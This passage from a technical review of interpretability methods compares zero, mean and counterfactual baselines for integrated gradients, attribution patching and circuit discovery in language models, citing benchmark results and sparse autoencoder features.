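The choice of input baseline can also leave a hidden unit with zero attribution. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, which attributes outputs to routes through a network, compared a black baseline with grey, white and mean images for one first-layer ReLU unit. With the grey, white and mean baselines, the unit was inactive at every sampled point of the path for nearly half of the 1,012 images, so every route through it got exactly zero attribution. On most of the other images, the attributions of almost all routes kept their sign when the baseline changed.

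#### Is completeness worth requiring?

One commenter on the post doubts the whole approach, seeing no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline or to require that attributions add up to anything. The commenter thinks no sensible method can deliver completeness, whether for networks or for decisions among people. A defender of the post tentatively replies that completeness keeps attributions normalised and that numbers without some bound hardly count as attributions, and points out that the post's title calls IG only "decent".

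For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, setting either feature to zero removes the whole output of 6, so ablation gives each feature 6, while IG gives each 3. A sceptic can reasonably say that each feature was necessary and that halving the credit obscures this. But anyone who wants shares of the output can't use 6 and 6, because they sum to 12. Giving up completeness doesn't remove the need for a baseline, since ablation also needs a value to replace the feature.

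The commenters also compare the methods' speed. Ablation is faster for a single connection. They estimate that measuring how every connection between two layers with $d$ features each affects the loss takes $d^2$ forward passes with ablation, and $d$ forward and backward passes per integration step with IG. With 1,000 features per layer and 50 steps, ablation takes a million forward passes and IG takes 50,000 forward and backward passes.

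### Attribution patching

Activation patching is the most common way to study internal parts of language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. The first uses the original prompt, the second uses a counterfactual prompt that lacks the relevant information, and the third swaps one component's activation between the first two. The change in output measures that component's effect. Researchers use these effects to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform a task.

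A separate run for each component is expensive, so attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient. In Li and Subramani's notation, with prompt $x$, counterfactual prompt $x'$, output measure $L$ and activation $a_c$ of component $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}.$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion around the original activation. It is also the one-step sum for IG with the counterfactual activation as the baseline and the sign reversed. *SAGE* (2024) counts two forward passes and one backward pass for the entire network.

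The estimate has the weaknesses of a single gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with exact patching and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, with effects overestimated about twofold. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known causes of these errors, including effects that cancel and a systematic bias from the softmax in attention.

A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points, typically five. It keeps the activation difference but usually moves the token embeddings from one prompt to the other, so the component's own activation may not follow a straight line. The completeness proof for IG therefore doesn't apply to these component scores.

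Zero or the component's mean can replace $a_c(x')$ as the baseline. Suppose that a component's output averages 100 and is 103 on this prompt and 98 on the counterfactual, and that the gradient with respect to this output is 2. The second column gives the results when 100 is subtracted from every output and a later bias adds it back.

| Baseline | Estimated effect | After the compensated shift |
|---|---|---|
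| Zero | −206 | −6 |
| Mean | −6 | −6 |
| Counterfactual prompt | −10 | −10 |

This happens in practice. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites an argument by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that replacing a head's output with zero is misleading when the head mainly adds a constant. In that paper, replacing the outputs of first-layer heads with their means over 1,000 samples raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the variation in those outputs across inputs mattered little to the model's accuracy.

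### What zero, the mean and a counterfactual prompt remove

Mean and counterfactual baselines give the same attributions before and after a compensated shift, but they remove less information than a zero baseline. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that zero removes everything a component contributes, while a mean or counterfactual activation removes only what varies across the chosen prompts and keeps anything constant, such as general grammar processing.

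They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the preceding characters are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information, but not if it is replaced with its value on another input, because that changes nothing the model uses. Three search algorithms had failed to recover the "true" circuit when that circuit was defined using zeros but the search used values from other inputs. Once Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both and scored individual connections, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

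The same dependence appears in real models. In indirect object identification, a standard task, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The paper that first described GPT-2's circuit for this task reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied what they replaced activations with, whether they ablated components or connections, and at which words they did so. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Replacing activations with counterfactual ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and the scores for means rose with the number of prompts averaged.

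Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline to fit the question. They suggest zero for someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and the mean for someone who takes that decision for granted. This advice is sound, but zero serves the first purpose only if no arbitrary offset separates zero from "no contribution". A compensated shift changes the answer that the zero baseline gives to the same question.

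A counterfactual prompt makes the comparison explicit and gives each component a value that it would have on some input. However, the prompt pair also defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the counterfactual swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name. A third run that mixes activations from the two prompts can also put the model in a state that neither prompt produces.

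### How much the circuits change

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares these baselines for attribution patching. Its main score measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. The best score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

| Test | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Name task, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
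| Name task, Gemma-2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Five tasks averaged, Llama-3.1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The counterfactual baseline scores best throughout, but the benchmark also uses counterfactual activations to test the circuits. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result partly for that reason. They also tested the baselines on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the score is the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one. The mean scored 0.78 there and the counterfactual 0.73. A third baseline, the constant that least harms the model's performance, scored 0.77 on the known circuit and 0.30 on GPT-2, about the same as the mean in both cases. The large advantage of counterfactuals on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that they find more accurate circuits.

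In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), EAP-IG was tested on three tasks. On one, it found a circuit of size 28 with the mean baseline and one of size 16 with counterfactual activations, at nearly equal errors (0.19 and 0.20). The reported overlap implies that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. On another task, the two circuits had sizes of 24 and 25 and differed by a single element. Computing the mean separately for each word position had a larger effect on the first task, so the term "mean baseline" does not fully specify a method. The position-specific mean gave a circuit of size 33 with an error of 0.41, and this circuit's overlap with the ordinary mean's circuit was only 0.30.

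However, different circuits need not mean different explanations. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. Circuits from repeated runs differed in structure but performed the same computation. A structural difference between the circuits from two baselines may therefore reflect only variation between runs.

#### When the replacement value matters

Some studies found a circuit with one baseline and tested it with another. Li and Subramani removed circuits of up to 10% of a model's components and measured the loss of accuracy. The losses with zero and mean baselines correlated at 0.97 across pairs of tasks. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) removed a few heads that make a model add one to its sums. Whether the baseline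 was zero, the mean or a value specific to each prompt, accuracy on the modified sums fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) instead keeps the circuit and replaces the connections outside it. The paper found its circuits using counterfactual activations. When it tested them using mean activations on a code documentation completion task, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one for Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the choice of replacement grows with the number of connections replaced. That would also explain why the studies that removed only a small part of the model found little difference.

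The pattern has exceptions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with a baseline of zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with activations from other prompts and 0.70 with matched noise, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method, which accounts for heads that compensate for each other, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four baselines. Part of the baseline's apparent effect came from ablating heads one at a time.

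In transformers, replacing activations with zero usually disrupts the model more than replacing them with their mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits had to be larger to perform well with zeros than with means, and explains that removing even an irrelevant component can push later ones outside their usual range. A less disruptive baseline isn't always better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) chose means over counterfactual activations because counterfactual activations made good scores too easy to achieve, and the resulting circuits looked unsatisfying on inspection. It also acknowledges the objection that means can put a model in unfamiliar states and remove variation it relies on.

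### Sparse autoencoder features

Zero is easier to defend as a baseline for features that are usually off. A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden vector as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active. In the autoencoders that Li and Subramani used, a feature is exactly zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. About 100 of some 16,000 features per layer were active on a typical token, so more than 99% were zero.

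The threshold, like the ReLU, prevents the compensated shifts that made zero arbitrary elsewhere, and most features are normally zero. A mean baseline would be worse here. If a feature is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1, a value it never takes. Setting thousands of features to such values at once would represent a token on which every feature is slightly active.

Ordinary neurons can behave in the same way. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) removed directions from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, the reverse of the usual result for transformer components. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) hypothesizes that neurons have a default activation, typically zero, and that moving them away from it adds noise,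 which would fit this result. If so, a histogram of a unit's activations is a better guide to its baseline than a general preference for zero or the mean. Zero is a natural baseline for a unit that is at zero most of the time, but not for one that hovers around 100.

The argument for a zero baseline applies to each feature separately. A feature that is active on nearly every token is rarely zero, and setting all features to zero at once is as unusual as any other extreme input. The autoencoder also fails to capture part of the hidden vector's variance, ranging from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one on Li and Subramani's prompts. They computed this remainder on the original prompt and held it fixed during ablations, so a good deal of information about the prompt could remain even with every feature at zero.
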